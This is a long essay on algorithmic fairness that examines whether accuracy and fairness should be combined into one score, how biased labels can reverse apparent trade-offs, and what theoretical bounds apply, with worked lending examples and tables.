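Expected utility theory assumes that the agent can rank any two lotteries. Many people cannot say how much accuracy they would give up for a smaller disparity, and that isn't obviously irrational. In *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) drop the assumption of a complete ranking and derive a set of weightings instead of one. One option is better than another only if it scores at least as well under every weighting in the set and better under some. For example, the publishers of a cancer benchmark may know only that w is above 0.2, so their set contains every weighting that fits. At the extreme, the set contains every combination of non-negative weights, and the agent can rank two classifiers only when one dominates the other. Evaluators who report accuracy and disparity separately and rule out only dominated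 classifiers are therefore consistent with this version of the theorem.

A second worry about expected utility is that the numbers may not measure what they are meant to. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves discusses the old complaint that utilities derived from choices between gambles need not measure well-being. She thinks the dispute is largely about words, but the same complaint has some force against Kinney. He uses the shape of u_M to express how much an agent cares about improvements at different levels, but the theorem derives that shape from the agent's attitudes to risk. With 1/x, a coin toss between a gap of 5 points (worth 20) and a gap of 20 points (worth 5) is worth 12.5, more than a certain gap of 10 points (worth 10). A person could care intensely about closing the last few points of a gap and still refuse that gamble when it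 affects how a court treats people.

Premise D is a Pareto condition, which means that it ties the agent's overall preference to the specialists' preferences when they are unanimous. It applies only when every specialist is indifferent between two options, so it allows negative weights, and a score that rewarded inaccuracy would satisfy it. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, showed which conditions determine the signs of the weights. If the agent must consider an option at least as good whenever every specialist does, no weight is negative. If the agent must also prefer any option that one specialist prefers and no other opposes, every weight is positive. This last condition is the dominance rule, which most people in the debate accept, so Kinney could have argued for the positive weights he imposes on the COMPAS example.

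He also concedes more than he has to. Citing the economist John Weymark, he grants that the linear form need not follow if one replaces D with weak Pareto, which only requires the agent to prefer whatever all the specialists strictly prefer. But De Meyer and Mongin prove that weak Pareto still gives a weighted sum, with no negative weights and at least one positive, provided that all the specialists agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options. A decent classifier and one that is worse on every measure make such a pair.

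Kinney responds at greater length to an objection from the economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. Two lotteries can look equally good to every specialist in advance even though only one of them might produce a very unfair algorithm, and it seems reasonable to avoid that one. Kinney answers that this matters when the utilities are the well-being of real people, because a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another. He says his specialists are imaginary, so no one is wronged. This answer is only partly convincing. Wilms and Heitz showed that a group fairness statistic is the average utility of decision subjects under some utility matrix, so the fairness specialist represents real people. The answer also undermines Kinney's case for D, which he presents as giving equal consideration to everybody's interests, because imaginary specialists have no interests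 to consider.

The argument depends most on the premise that the measures are independent. Suppose a hospital faces the two coin tosses from the proof. The first gives it either a model that is both accurate and fair or one that is neither. The second gives it either an accurate but unfair model or a fair but inaccurate one. According to D, the hospital should not care which coin it tosses. But a classifier that rejects everybody has no gap, and a hospital may reasonably think that such fairness is worth nothing. If it values a model at a × f, the first toss, between (1, 1) and (0, 0), has an expected value of 0.5, and the second has an expected value of 0. Another hospital might choose the second toss to be sure of avoiding a model that is neither accurate nor fair.

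Kinney anticipates preferences like these and replies that the theorem still holds if some of the utility functions depend on several measures at once. That is true, but the theorem then rules out very little, because any formula is a weighted sum of itself. The hospital, for example, can enter a × f as one of its utility functions and give it a weight of 1. So supporters of a linear score have to argue, for the application at hand, that the value of a smaller gap does not depend on how accurate the classifier is.

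### A form without weights

Even someone who accepts every premise of the argument learns only the form of the score, not its weights. Kinney says he deliberately takes no stand on the weights, which people should settle by deliberation, and he doubts that they are "derivable from first principles". He cites Selbst and colleagues, who warn about formal answers to contextual problems. He thinks the weights and the utility functions are proper subjects for moral and political debate, and excludes only the step of adding them up.

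The cancer clinic with w = 0.95 and the furniture retailer with w = 0.05 are both consistent with the theorem. The clinic would violate it only if the clinic's own choices were inconsistent with each other. Even for a single agent, the theorem does not always determine the weights. According to Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, the weights are unique, apart from their overall scale, if for each individual there are two lotteries that differ only for that individual. The true positive gap and the false negative gap are always equal, so a score that included both could divide the weight between them in any way.

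The theorem is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks that weighing accuracy against fairness is always a mistake. It doesn't support using one weight for everyone, and Kinney doesn't claim that it does.

### Undeclared weights

The practical argument for a single number is that a lender who sees accuracy and fairness reported separately still has to choose one classifier to deploy. As the lending example in the first section showed, that choice implies a weight even if nobody sets one. *A fungibility theorem*, a post on a decision theory forum, generalises this point. If a decision maker can also choose at random between policies, then every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives, with no negative weights. Other people can criticise the weights only if they know what they are.

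One commenter on the post objected that a sensible procedure may need different weights for different sets of options. A cap on disparity works like this, but it can sacrifice a lot of accuracy for a small reduction in disparity. Suppose the lender in the first section's example caps the gap at 15 points. In its first city, it chooses B, with an accuracy of 81.5% and a gap of 10 points, over C, with 80% and no gap. In a second city of the same size, it can choose P, with 82% and a gap of 16 points, or Q, with 70% and a gap of 14 points, and the cap forces it to choose Q.

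| | Average accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| B and Q (gap capped at 15 points) | 75.75% | 12 points |
| C and P | 81% | 8 points |

The lender refused to give up 1.5 points of accuracy to close 10 points of the gap in one city, but gave up 12 points to close 2 in the other. A single exchange rate for both cities, anywhere from 0.15 to 6 points of accuracy per point of the gap, would have given it more accuracy and less disparity. If the same reasoning held for any two applications, it would yield a universal exchange rate.

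The extension assumes that a one-point increase in the fairness gap in one place can be offset by a one-point decrease in another. A lender with two branches might accept this on average. Rejected applicants at one branch might not, since they gain nothing from parity at the other, and a legal limit would apply to each branch separately. The assumption fails between cancer screening and furniture catalogues, because a more even mailing list cannot make up for missed cancers. Someone who weighs harms consistently across the two will give a one-point gap a different weight in each.

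### Four debiasing methods and four winners

A debiasing method usually has a setting that controls how much accuracy it gives up for fairness, so it produces a curve of models. To compare methods, researchers in language processing picked one model from each curve, but they didn't all use the same rule. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, found at least five. Some researchers took the model with the lowest loss (the error that training minimises) or the highest accuracy, and so ignored fairness. Others judged the curve by eye, set a limit on one objective and optimised the other, or took the model closest to an ideal point.

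Han and colleagues measured the consequences on a collection of online biographies, from which a model has to guess which of 28 professions a person has. They compared four groups, defined by gender and by whether the person came from a wealthy country. Of the four methods they tested, INLP repeatedly strips out of the text's numerical representation whatever reveals the group. ADV, DADV and A-ADV train the model against an adversary that tries to recover the group. Han and colleagues scored each selected model by its distance to utopia, the point at which accuracy and fairness are both perfect:

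distance = √((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²)

The table gives the distances, multiplied by 100, under seven selection rules. Smaller is better, except in the last row.

| How the model was selected | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest distance | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | **36.9** |
| Highest accuracy | **41.9** | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 |
| Highest accuracy, at least 5 points fairer | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | **39.5** |
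| Highest accuracy, at least 10 points fairer | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | **39.0** |
| Greatest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | **39.9** | 62.1 |
| Greatest fairness, losing at most 5 points of accuracy | 41.9 | 41.2 | **40.4** | 43.8 |
| Greatest fairness, losing at most 10 points of accuracy | 41.9 | **41.2** | 41.9 | 42.8 |
| No selection: area under the curve (larger is better) | 39.8 | 43.6 | **44.5** | 44.0 |

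Each of the four methods ranks first at least once, so the inventor of any of them could have published an honest table with their own method on top. Han and colleagues propose using the area under the trade-off curve instead, because it scores the whole curve and nobody has to select a model. DADV scores slightly higher than A-ADV on this measure. They also offer a partial area that leaves out regions of very low accuracy or fairness, for users who would never accept them.

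They also point out that the fairness figure is itself a composite. Their survey lists nine ways to combine results across groups and three ways to combine them across classes, and each choice determines how much the worst-treated group or profession counts. A complete report would give a table of correct and mistaken predictions for each group, which Han and colleagues recommend publishing. For this dataset, that comes to 4 × 28² = 3,136 numbers per model. That is too many to compare directly, so every evaluator condenses them, and combining accuracy and fairness into one number takes only one more step than reporting them separately.

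### What the common scores assume

A declared rule makes results comparable, but its numbers still depend on value judgements. Ranking models by distance to utopia is the same as ranking them by −(1 − accuracy)² − (1 − fairness)², which is Kinney's weighted sum with equal weights and a particular pair of utility functions. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the distance assumes users have no preference for one objective over the other, and they point to weighted versions for those who do. Even with equal weights, the amount of accuracy that one point of fairness is worth varies between models, and nobody chose those amounts for a reason to do with biographies. At the INLP model in the first row, with 81.4% accuracy and 62.4% fairness, one more point of fairness is worth about 2 points of accuracy. At the DADV model, with 68.1% accuracy and 79.5% fairness, it is worth about 0.6.

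The ranking also depends on where the ideal point, or utopia, is placed. No method in the experiment got much above 82% accuracy, so the ideal point could reasonably go there instead of at 100%. For the same four models, the distances become 23.8 for ADV, 24.5 for A-ADV, 24.8 for DADV and 37.6 for INLP, which moves ADV from third place to first. The accuracy of the three adversarial methods had a standard deviation of about 5 points, so neither ranking of those three is reliable. Still, declaring a formula does not remove the arbitrariness that Han and colleagues found in model selection. The area under the curve avoids this problem, since moving the ideal point adds the same amount for every method.

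The table also uses distance to utopia to judge models that people selected for other reasons. A user who wants the fairest model that loses at most 10 points of accuracy would prefer DADV's, with a fairness of 67.0%, to ADV's, with 64.5%. ADV wins that row only because its model is closer to utopia, which is not this user's criterion.

INLP's fairest model has a fairness of 100% and an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors make up 30% of the training biographies, so a model that called everybody a professor would do about as well. An additive score gives such a model the maximum for fairness, which is the same problem that independence has. The full area under the curve also gives INLP credit for models at this end of its range, which nobody would want to use. The partial area can exclude them, but somebody first has to decide how much accuracy is enough, and a hospital and a recruitment site would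 choose different thresholds. The area also rates methods rather than individual models, so a researcher can use it to choose which method to develop further, but a hospital can't use it to choose which model to install.

Han and colleagues themselves say model selection should depend on the domain. Since their paper, some researchers in medical imaging have used composites such as equity-scaled AUC, which lowers a model's score when its performance differs between groups. Others in the field, including Özbulak and colleagues, choose not to fix a balance between accuracy and fairness.

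The argument from practice does show that researchers should declare their selection rule before they see the results, and that everyone in a comparison should use the same rule. This does not require a single rule for all purposes. Benchmark designers could fix all seven of Han and colleagues' rules in advance, report a row of results for each, and judge each row by its own goal. A hospital that can accept losing 5 points of accuracy would then read the row for 5 points, and inventors could not choose the row that made their method look best.

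## The case that accuracy and fairness are not in general conflict

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a conference draft by a law professor at Oxford, Cofone (2025) argues that accuracy and fairness are not in general two goals to balance. Evaluators who report the two separately and those who combine them into one score both treat them that way. Accuracy is measured against a particular label, and Cofone argues that the label only stands in for what the decision maker wants to know. An employer wants people who will be good at the job, but no dataset records that about applicants, so developers often train a model to find people who resemble those the company hired before. If past managers overlooked women who would have been good at the job, a model that agrees with those managers less often may be better at finding good employees.

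Cofone does not deny that conflicts occur, and accepts that there is a real trade-off when three conditions hold:

1. The fairness measure ignores whether predictions are correct, as demographic parity does.
2. The label closely tracks what the decision maker wants to know.
3. The label is not biased.

Detecting skin cancer from photographs can meet all three. A biopsy shows whether a mole is a melanoma, and melanoma is more common in people with light skin. A clinic that flagged equal shares of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients would order needless biopsies or miss cancers. Cofone considers such cases uncommon.

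Conflicts are probably more common than these conditions imply, because the first two are too strict. Cofone argues that equalised odds cannot conflict with accuracy because it is defined by error rates, but error rates can be equal without being low. In the first section's lending example, the most accurate classifier got 82.5% of decisions right and the one that satisfied equalised odds got 80%, even though the label was assumed to be correct. The second condition is too strict because a label can be unreliable without being biased. Suppose 20% of labels are wrong at random, at the same rate for everyone. A classifier with a true accuracy of a then has a measured accuracy of 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a. A true loss of 5 percentage points is measured as a loss of 3, so random noise makes a conflict look smaller but does not remove it. That leaves bias in the label as the important condition.

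Cofone also draws on research by Emily Black and colleagues, who point out that many different models usually reach about the same accuracy on a problem. Some of these models treat groups more evenly than others, so a developer can often replace a dominated model with a fairer one without losing accuracy. Some field studies have also found little or no conflict between accuracy and fairness in practice. These findings are a good reason to search harder for fairer models, but they don't resolve the choices that remain on the frontier.

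### Four assumptions in trade-off research

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, criticise the whole field. They argue that researchers state their mathematical assumptions carefully but leave four assumptions about values unexamined:

1. Accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed.
2. Mathematical equality between groups is an adequate model of fairness.
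3. It is possible to measure accuracy and fairness without considering history.
4. Collecting more data about disadvantaged people is a reasonable way to ease the trade-off.

Cooper and Abrams compare the usual frontier diagram to a company dividing a fixed stock of steel between cars and planes, where making more of one means making less of the other. They also note that researchers write about the "cost of fairness" but hardly ever about the cost of accuracy, which puts the burden of justification on fairness. Their complaint about the language is fair, but computing a frontier does not create a conflict. If one classifier is best on both objectives, the computed frontier will be a single point.

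One objection to equality as a model of fairness rests on affirmative action, which treats applicants differently because past discrimination has made the same test score mean different things for different people. A separate objection to collecting more data is that it often amounts to surveillance. US authorities have a long history of watching the groups that such data collection is meant to help. Disclosure is also riskier for some people than for others, as when a trans person discloses their gender identity. A developer could therefore improve both accuracy and measured fairness while imposing burdens that neither metric includes. Adding those burdens to the list of objectives would address this, but the developer would then have more objectives to balance.

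The assumption about history is the most serious. US lenders used to deny loans to qualified Black applicants, and some records mark those applicants as likely defaulters. A model trained and tested on such records scores as more accurate when it repeats the lenders' mistakes. Cooper and Abrams conclude that the trade-off in trade-off research is a tautology, because it sets fairness against past unfairness. Decisions can also distort later labels, for instance if detaining a defendant before trial makes a later arrest more likely.

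"Tautology" is too strong a word for most labels, which mix real information with bias. A model that ignored lending records would avoid their bias but also lose their accurate information about who repays. How much the bias matters varies with the data.

### How a biased label reverses the result

Suppose two groups of 100 loan applicants each contain 50 people with a strong credit file and 50 with a weak one. The groups are equally creditworthy, so the best rule for both is to lend to everyone with a strong file. The training labels come from past loan officers, who judged group 1 correctly but recorded a random half of the creditworthy people in group 2 as bad risks.

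| | Would repay | Recorded as creditworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1, strong file (50 people) | 40 | 40 |
| Group 1, weak file (50 people) | 10 | 10 |
| Group 2, strong file (50 people) | 40 | 20 |
| Group 2, weak file (50 people) | 10 | 5 |

An algorithm that maximises accuracy on these labels accepts a set of applicants only if most of them are labelled creditworthy. Only 20 of the 50 people with strong files in group 2 are labelled creditworthy, so the algorithm rejects everyone in group 2.

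The developer now adds an equal opportunity constraint, which requires equal true positive rates on the recorded labels. In group 1, lending to everyone with a strong file gives loans to 40 of the 50 people recorded as creditworthy, a true positive rate of 80%. In group 2, the rate is zero. The most accurate way to equalise the rates is to lend to people with strong files in group 2 as well. This gives loans to 20 of the 25 people recorded as creditworthy in that group, which is also 80%.

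| | Accuracy on the recorded labels | Accuracy on repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 77.5% | 65% |
| With the constraint | 72.5% | 80% |

A developer who has only the records will report that the fairness constraint lowered accuracy by 5 points, when it actually raised it by 15. The same error enters any score that weights accuracy against fairness. With the score from the first section, accuracy − λ × gap, the unconstrained model has a recorded gap of 80 points, so it scores higher for any λ below 0.0625. A lender who cared only about accuracy would therefore choose the less accurate model.

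### When a constraint recovers the right classifier

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved a general version of this result. They consider two kinds of bias in data about a disadvantaged group. In labelling bias, each positive example from the group is mislabelled as negative with some fixed probability, as in the lending example. In under-representation bias, each positive example from the group is left out of the data with some fixed probability. Under either or both, among the classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity, the one that is most accurate on the biased data is the best possible classifier for the true population. Even a developer who cares only about accuracy then has a reason to impose equal opportunity.

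The proof assumes unlimited data, and it needs these conditions:

- The best classifier selects the same share of each group.
- It has the same error rate in each group, and its errors fall at random.
- The bias depends only on a person's group and true outcome, not on anything else about them.
- The labels are not too noisy, and the group with sound data is large enough.

The lending example meets them all. To see why equal opportunity works where other criteria fail, take the right rule, lending to everyone with a strong file, and measure it on different data:

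| | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Group 2, with half of the creditworthy people mislabelled | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Group 2, with half of the creditworthy people missing | 40% | 80% | 20% |

Both kinds of bias affect creditworthy people at random, so those still recorded as creditworthy are a representative sample of the whole group, and the true positive rate stays at 80%. Mislabelling doubles the false positive rate, because many good loans appear in the records as mistakes. Requiring equalised odds would therefore rule out the best classifier, as would requiring demographic parity when people are missing from the data. Blum and Stangl find that neither criterion recovers the best classifier in as wide a range of cases as equal opportunity does.

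The last two conditions matter in practice. If the loan officers had made all 25 of their mistakes on people with strong files, the right rule's true positive rate in group 2 would be 60%, and the constraint would exclude it. If group 2 were more than three times the size of group 1, the most accurate way to equalise the true positive rates would be to reject everybody in both groups. The same would be true if outcomes were noisier, for instance if 30 of the 50 people with strong files and 20 of the 50 with weak files would repay. In both cases the constraint lowers accuracy on true repayment as well as on the records.

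The most restrictive assumption is that the best classifier treats the groups alike, which implies equal base rates. Blum and Stangl adopt it to avoid the impossibility results that arise when base rates differ. They admit that it will not hold everywhere, but point to crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the theorem to any data distribution and any class of classifiers, but still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair. These theorems therefore assume that the conflict exists only in the recorded data. They prove that a measured conflict can be an illusion, but not how often this happens.

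### Experiments with two sets of labels

Testing this on real people requires data with both a biased label and a better one. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used one of the few such datasets, which covers 856 school students. Volunteers in an earlier study had read facts about each student and guessed whether the student would succeed. Defrance and colleagues trained small neural networks on these guesses, using a range of methods to reduce disparities by sex and by the parents' education. They tested each model against both the guesses and how the students actually did, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

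Fairer models were less accurate when scored against the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when scored against the real outcomes. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses also did worse on the real outcomes, so anyone who had only the guesses would have chosen the wrong method. However, the dataset is small, and its biased labels are guesses by volunteers with limited information, not judgments by teachers or employers. Defrance and colleagues also expect some bias to remain in the real outcomes.

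The same benchmark includes a case where the trade-off remains even with a sound label. Defrance and colleagues used US census data on 1.1 million people to predict who has public health insurance, a label they consider free of label bias. Without any fairness method, accuracy was 78.8%, and one group's selection rate differed from the overall rate by 50%. Only two of the ten methods could reduce the largest such difference to 10%. The better of them, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, reached an accuracy of 77.5%, a small loss that label bias does not explain.

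In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) imagine a fair world in which some fairness criterion holds, and show that whether enforcing the criterion on biased data leads back to that world depends on the kind of bias. Enforcing demographic parity works under label bias, because mislabelling removes no applicants from the data, so a model's selection rates are the same in the records as in reality. It generally fails under selection bias, where the data omit some people. Even the right model for the fair world can then show a disparity on the biased data, and a developer who trains the model to remove that disparity will overcorrect.

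The last row of the table above illustrates this. When half of group 2's creditworthy people are missing, 20 of the remaining 30 people with strong files are still creditworthy, so an ordinary algorithm finds the right rule on its own. That rule selects 50% of group 1 and 40% of those left in group 2. Closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy means also lending to about one in six people with weak files in group 2. In the full population, the resulting model would select 58% of group 2 and 50% of group 1, and accuracy on repayment would fall from 80% to 77.5%.

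Favier and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data in which the label was independent of the group. They added increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias, trained on the biased data, tested on the fair data, and averaged ten runs. They compared a plain random forest with four fairness methods. Adversarial debiasing performed best under label bias, but it overcorrected and performed poorly under selection bias. Reweighing, which gives some training examples more influence than others, should in theory suit selection bias, but it did worse than expected. Favier and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suspect that random forests respond weakly to the weights. An earlier simulation by Wick and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Their fairness methods improved results on fair data under label bias, but the only method that held up under selection bias was one that could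 measure disparity on an unbiased sample.

### Conflicts that remain, and labels nobody has

Even so, researchers can prove that accuracy and fairness conflict in many cases once the label, the population and the fairness measure are fixed. In the simplest case, from *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, the most accurate model makes more mistakes in one group and nobody can improve it there, so the only way to equalise the error rates is to do worse in the other group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) denies that there is a generic trade-off, because a more accurate score leaves less total unfairness to divide among the criteria. But that helps only a developer who can still make the score more accurate.

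The other difficulty is that a better label is often unavailable, and the right correction can rarely be worked out from the biased data alone, although the data can rule out some explanations. In one of Favier and colleagues' invented datasets, 45 of 63 men and 10 of 37 women have a positive label. Every man with a doctorate is positive and every man with only a bachelor's degree is negative. This could not happen if some men's labels had changed at random, so the men's true rate must be 71%. Two thirds of the women with doctorates are positive, so at most a third of the qualified women can have been wrongly labelled negative, and the women's true rate is at most 15 in 37, or 41%. Random label bias therefore cannot explain the whole gap between men and women. But the data are consistent with men and women with the same degree being equally qualified, and a third of the qualified women being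 wrongly labelled negative. Usually many explanations fit, and Favier and colleagues conclude that nobody can choose the right cut-offs without outside knowledge.

This is a problem for the boldest claims about criminal justice. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025) trained models on the COMPAS data under increasingly strict demographic parity. Near parity, accuracy on the recorded outcome fell by 30.93% for Black defendants and by 4.51% for everyone else. They argue that this is not a real loss of accuracy, because the record reflects whom the police arrest. Black people make up 29% of US drug arrests, for example, but only an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. That is good evidence that the label is biased, but it does not show that the bias is large enough for the constraint to have made predictions of actual crime more accurate.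 They also note that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist, so nobody can measure that accuracy. In a footnote to his draft, Cofone concedes that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also describe an earlier study of mortgages by Khern-am-nuai and Leying Zou. A fairness method cut the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points, and raised the number of Black applicants approved from 4,722 to 12,494. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. The label was whether a lender had approved the application, so accuracy measured agreement with past lenders' decisions. They tell lenders not to worry about the loss of accuracy. But the label does not record repayment, so the results cannot show whether the additional borrowers would repay, or whether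 lenders should worry.

A developer without the true outcomes can still work out how biased the label would have to be. In the lending example, the records call 20 of the 50 people with strong files in group 2 creditworthy. If the officers mislabelled a share v of the creditworthy people in that group at random, the true number is 20/(1 − v), and lending to all 50 improves accuracy if that number is above 25. The same records and the same constraint then give these results:

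| Share of creditworthy people in group 2 mislabelled | Effect of the constraint on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | −5 points |
| 20% | 0 |
| 33% | +5 points |
| 50% | +15 points |

Both the size and the sign of the trade-off depend on v, which the records do not contain. An evaluator who reports a loss of 5 points is assuming that v is zero, and one who denies any loss is assuming that v is above 20%. The lender could estimate v by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject. This is harder for a court, because releasing more defendants would still show only which of them the police arrest.

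## What determines which combinations are attainable

Suppose the lender has dealt with these problems, so its labels are sound and it knows every applicant's chance of repaying. The combinations of accuracy and disparity it can reach then depend on its applicants. Theorists have asked whether the frontier of these combinations looks the same in every application. If it did, an evaluator with one exchange rate between accuracy and disparity would at least recommend the same compromise everywhere.

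### The price of equal selection rates

The simplest general result concerns demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, studied methods that strip the data of anything that reveals a person's group. They proved that under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between the base rates. This holds for every classifier, however the developer trained it. The proof takes three steps:

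1. In a group with base rate p, a classifier selects a share s. The selected people are the qualified ones, minus the false negatives, plus the false positives. So s = p − FN + FP, where FN and FP are shares of the whole group.
2. The distance between s and p is therefore |FP − FN|. This cannot exceed FP + FN, which is the group's error rate.
3. Demographic parity makes s the same in both groups. The two error rates then add up to at least |s − p₁| + |s − p₂|, which is never less than |p₁ − p₂|, because s cannot be close to two numbers that are far apart.

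With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.1 or more. A lender who knew exactly who would repay could reach this minimum in several ways. Lending to 50% of each group means 20 bad loans per 100 members of group 2 and no mistakes in group 1. Lending to 30% of each group means refusing 20 good borrowers per 100 members of group 1 and making no mistakes in group 2. Lending to 40% of each group means 10 mistakes per 100 members in each group.

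The bound does not depend on the sizes of the groups. If group 1 makes up 90% of applicants, the first policy has an overall error rate of 2% and the second 18%. A lender who looks only at overall accuracy will choose the first policy, under which all the errors affect the minority group.

This lender can satisfy equal opportunity without losing accuracy, because lending to exactly the people who will repay gives both groups a true positive rate of 100%.

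The bound applies to whatever label the evaluator uses. In the main lending example from the last section, 50% of group 1 and 25% of group 2 were recorded as creditworthy, so under equal selection rates the two groups' error rates, measured against those records, had to add up to at least 0.25. The groups' actual repayment rates were equal, so the bound was zero when errors were measured against repayment.

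If the lender tolerates some gap between the selection rates, the bound falls by the size of that gap. Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census records from 1994. They trained a neural network to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. They then trained it against an adversary, itself trained to recover a person's sex, and increased the adversary's influence step by step. The figures below are percentages, and the lower bound is the base rate difference of 19.7 minus the selection gap.

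| Adversary's influence | Selection gap | Lower bound on the sum of error rates | Actual sum | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 0.8 | 27.5 | 15.7 |
| 0.1 | 19.0 | 0.7 | 27.8 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 16.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 16.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 16.9 | 36.0 | 20.1 |

Between the first row and the fourth, the bound rises by almost 16 points, but the actual sum rises by only 2 and the overall error rate by 0.9. The network was already making so many errors that it could close most of the gap largely by making different ones. The last step added 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points. The difference in base rates sets a minimum for the errors, but it is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a real classifier will lose.

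Zhao and Gordon also proved that making the two groups' data look alike limits the difference between their error rates, provided that outcomes are fairly predictable and the best rule is similar for both groups. In the experiment, this difference fell only from 11.5 points without the adversary to 11.2 with the adversary at its strongest.

### What it costs to reverse a decision

The accuracy lost by narrowing a gap between groups depends on whose decisions change. Lending to an applicant with probability p of repaying is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and refusing them is a mistake with probability p. Reversing the more accurate decision therefore adds |2p − 1| expected mistakes. Refusing an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying adds 0.8 expected mistakes, refusing one at 55% adds 0.1, and at 50% either decision is equally accurate. A developer who wants a smaller gap loses the least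 accuracy by starting with the applicants closest to 50%.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the best rule for any exchange rate between performance and demographic parity. It is to select a person if

p > c + λ × (q − k)

where c is the cut-off without any concern for fairness and λ is the exchange rate. The probability that the person belongs to group 1, given the data the classifier may use, is q. The constant k depends on how one measures disparity, and for the difference in selection rates it is one half when the groups are equally large. A lender that uses the applicant's group knows that q is either 1 or 0, so it has one fixed cut-off per group. With c = 0.5, k = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, these are 60% for group 1 and 40% for group 2. A lender that does not use the group has a cut-off that varies from person to person. An applicant whose other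 details suggest a 90% chance of belonging to group 1 would need a 58% chance of repaying. Under equal opportunity, the correction multiplies p instead of shifting the cut-off.

Later work keeps this form. According to *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024), a developer can build the right thresholds into a model by penalising mistakes differently in each group during training. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) extends the threshold correction to several protected characteristics at once.

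An invented lender with 100 applicants in each group shows how the price arises. The base rates are again 50% and 30%.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 10 |
| 60% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 20 | 40 |
| 10% | 30 | 50 |

If the lender sets the cut-off at a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, it accepts 50 people from group 1 and 10 from group 2, and 78% of its decisions are right. Demographic parity requires it to reverse 40 decisions. Reversing a decision adds the fewest expected mistakes, 0.2 each, when the applicant is from group 1 with a 60% chance of repayment or from group 2 with a 40% chance. Accepting all 40 of the group 2 applicants with a 40% chance adds 8 expected mistakes among 200 applicants, so accuracy falls to 74%.

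Equal opportunity requires the lender to accept the same share of good borrowers from each group. It accepts 39 of 50 in group 1 (78%) and 9 of 30 in group 2 (30%). If it also accepts 36 of the group 2 applicants who have a 40% chance of repaying, group 2's share rises to 78% and accuracy is 74.4%.

The same 200 people give different answers if the lender knows more about them, or less:

| What the lender knows | Best accuracy | With demographic parity | With equal opportunity |
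|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly who will repay | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| The chances in the table above | 78% | 74% | 74.4% |
| Only each applicant's group | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the last row, the lender is most accurate when it refuses everybody, which satisfies both criteria. Demographic parity lowers accuracy by 10 points, 4 points or nothing, depending on the row, although the base rates are the same in every row. Equal opportunity lowers accuracy most in the middle row and not at all in the first and last. Better information makes the lender more accurate under parity, but it increases accuracy without parity by more. If a study finds that parity lowers accuracy only slightly, the reason may therefore be that its model predicts badly.

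Menon and Williamson prove that the frontier is convex: each further point of fairness requires giving up at least as much accuracy as the one before, because the closest decisions are reversed first. The result covers differences between selection rates, but not ratios like the one in the 80% rule. How sharply the curve bends depends on the population, which they illustrate with people spread evenly along a line. If everyone to the right of a certain point is qualified and nobody to the left is, every reversed decision adds one mistake, so the trade-off is a straight line. The trade-off is a curve if the chance of being qualified rises gradually along the line.

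They measure fairness by how little a classifier's decisions would help someone guess a person's group. They show that fairness requires no loss of accuracy up to the level that the best unconstrained classifier already reaches. This range is narrower when the traits that predict the outcome also predict the group.

### When both groups can lose

Liang and colleagues compare the groups' error rates instead of their selection rates. They plot each algorithm as a point, with group 1's error rate on one axis and group 2's on the other, so the two groups have equal error rates at any point on the diagonal. They let a developer apply one algorithm to a random part of the population and another to the rest, which makes every point on the line segment between two attainable points attainable too.

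Their frontier has to serve people with very different views. They assume only that one algorithm is better than another if neither group's error rate is higher, the gap is no wider, and at least one of the three is smaller. A utilitarian, who minimises the error rate of the population as a whole, can accept this. So can a follower of John Rawls, who minimises the higher of the two error rates, and an egalitarian, who minimises the gap and considers overall error only to break ties. The frontier consists of every point that somebody with such preferences would choose. One can trace all of it by varying the weights in a simple score,

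score = −γ₁ × error₁ − γ₂ × error₂ − γ_f × |error₁ − error₂|

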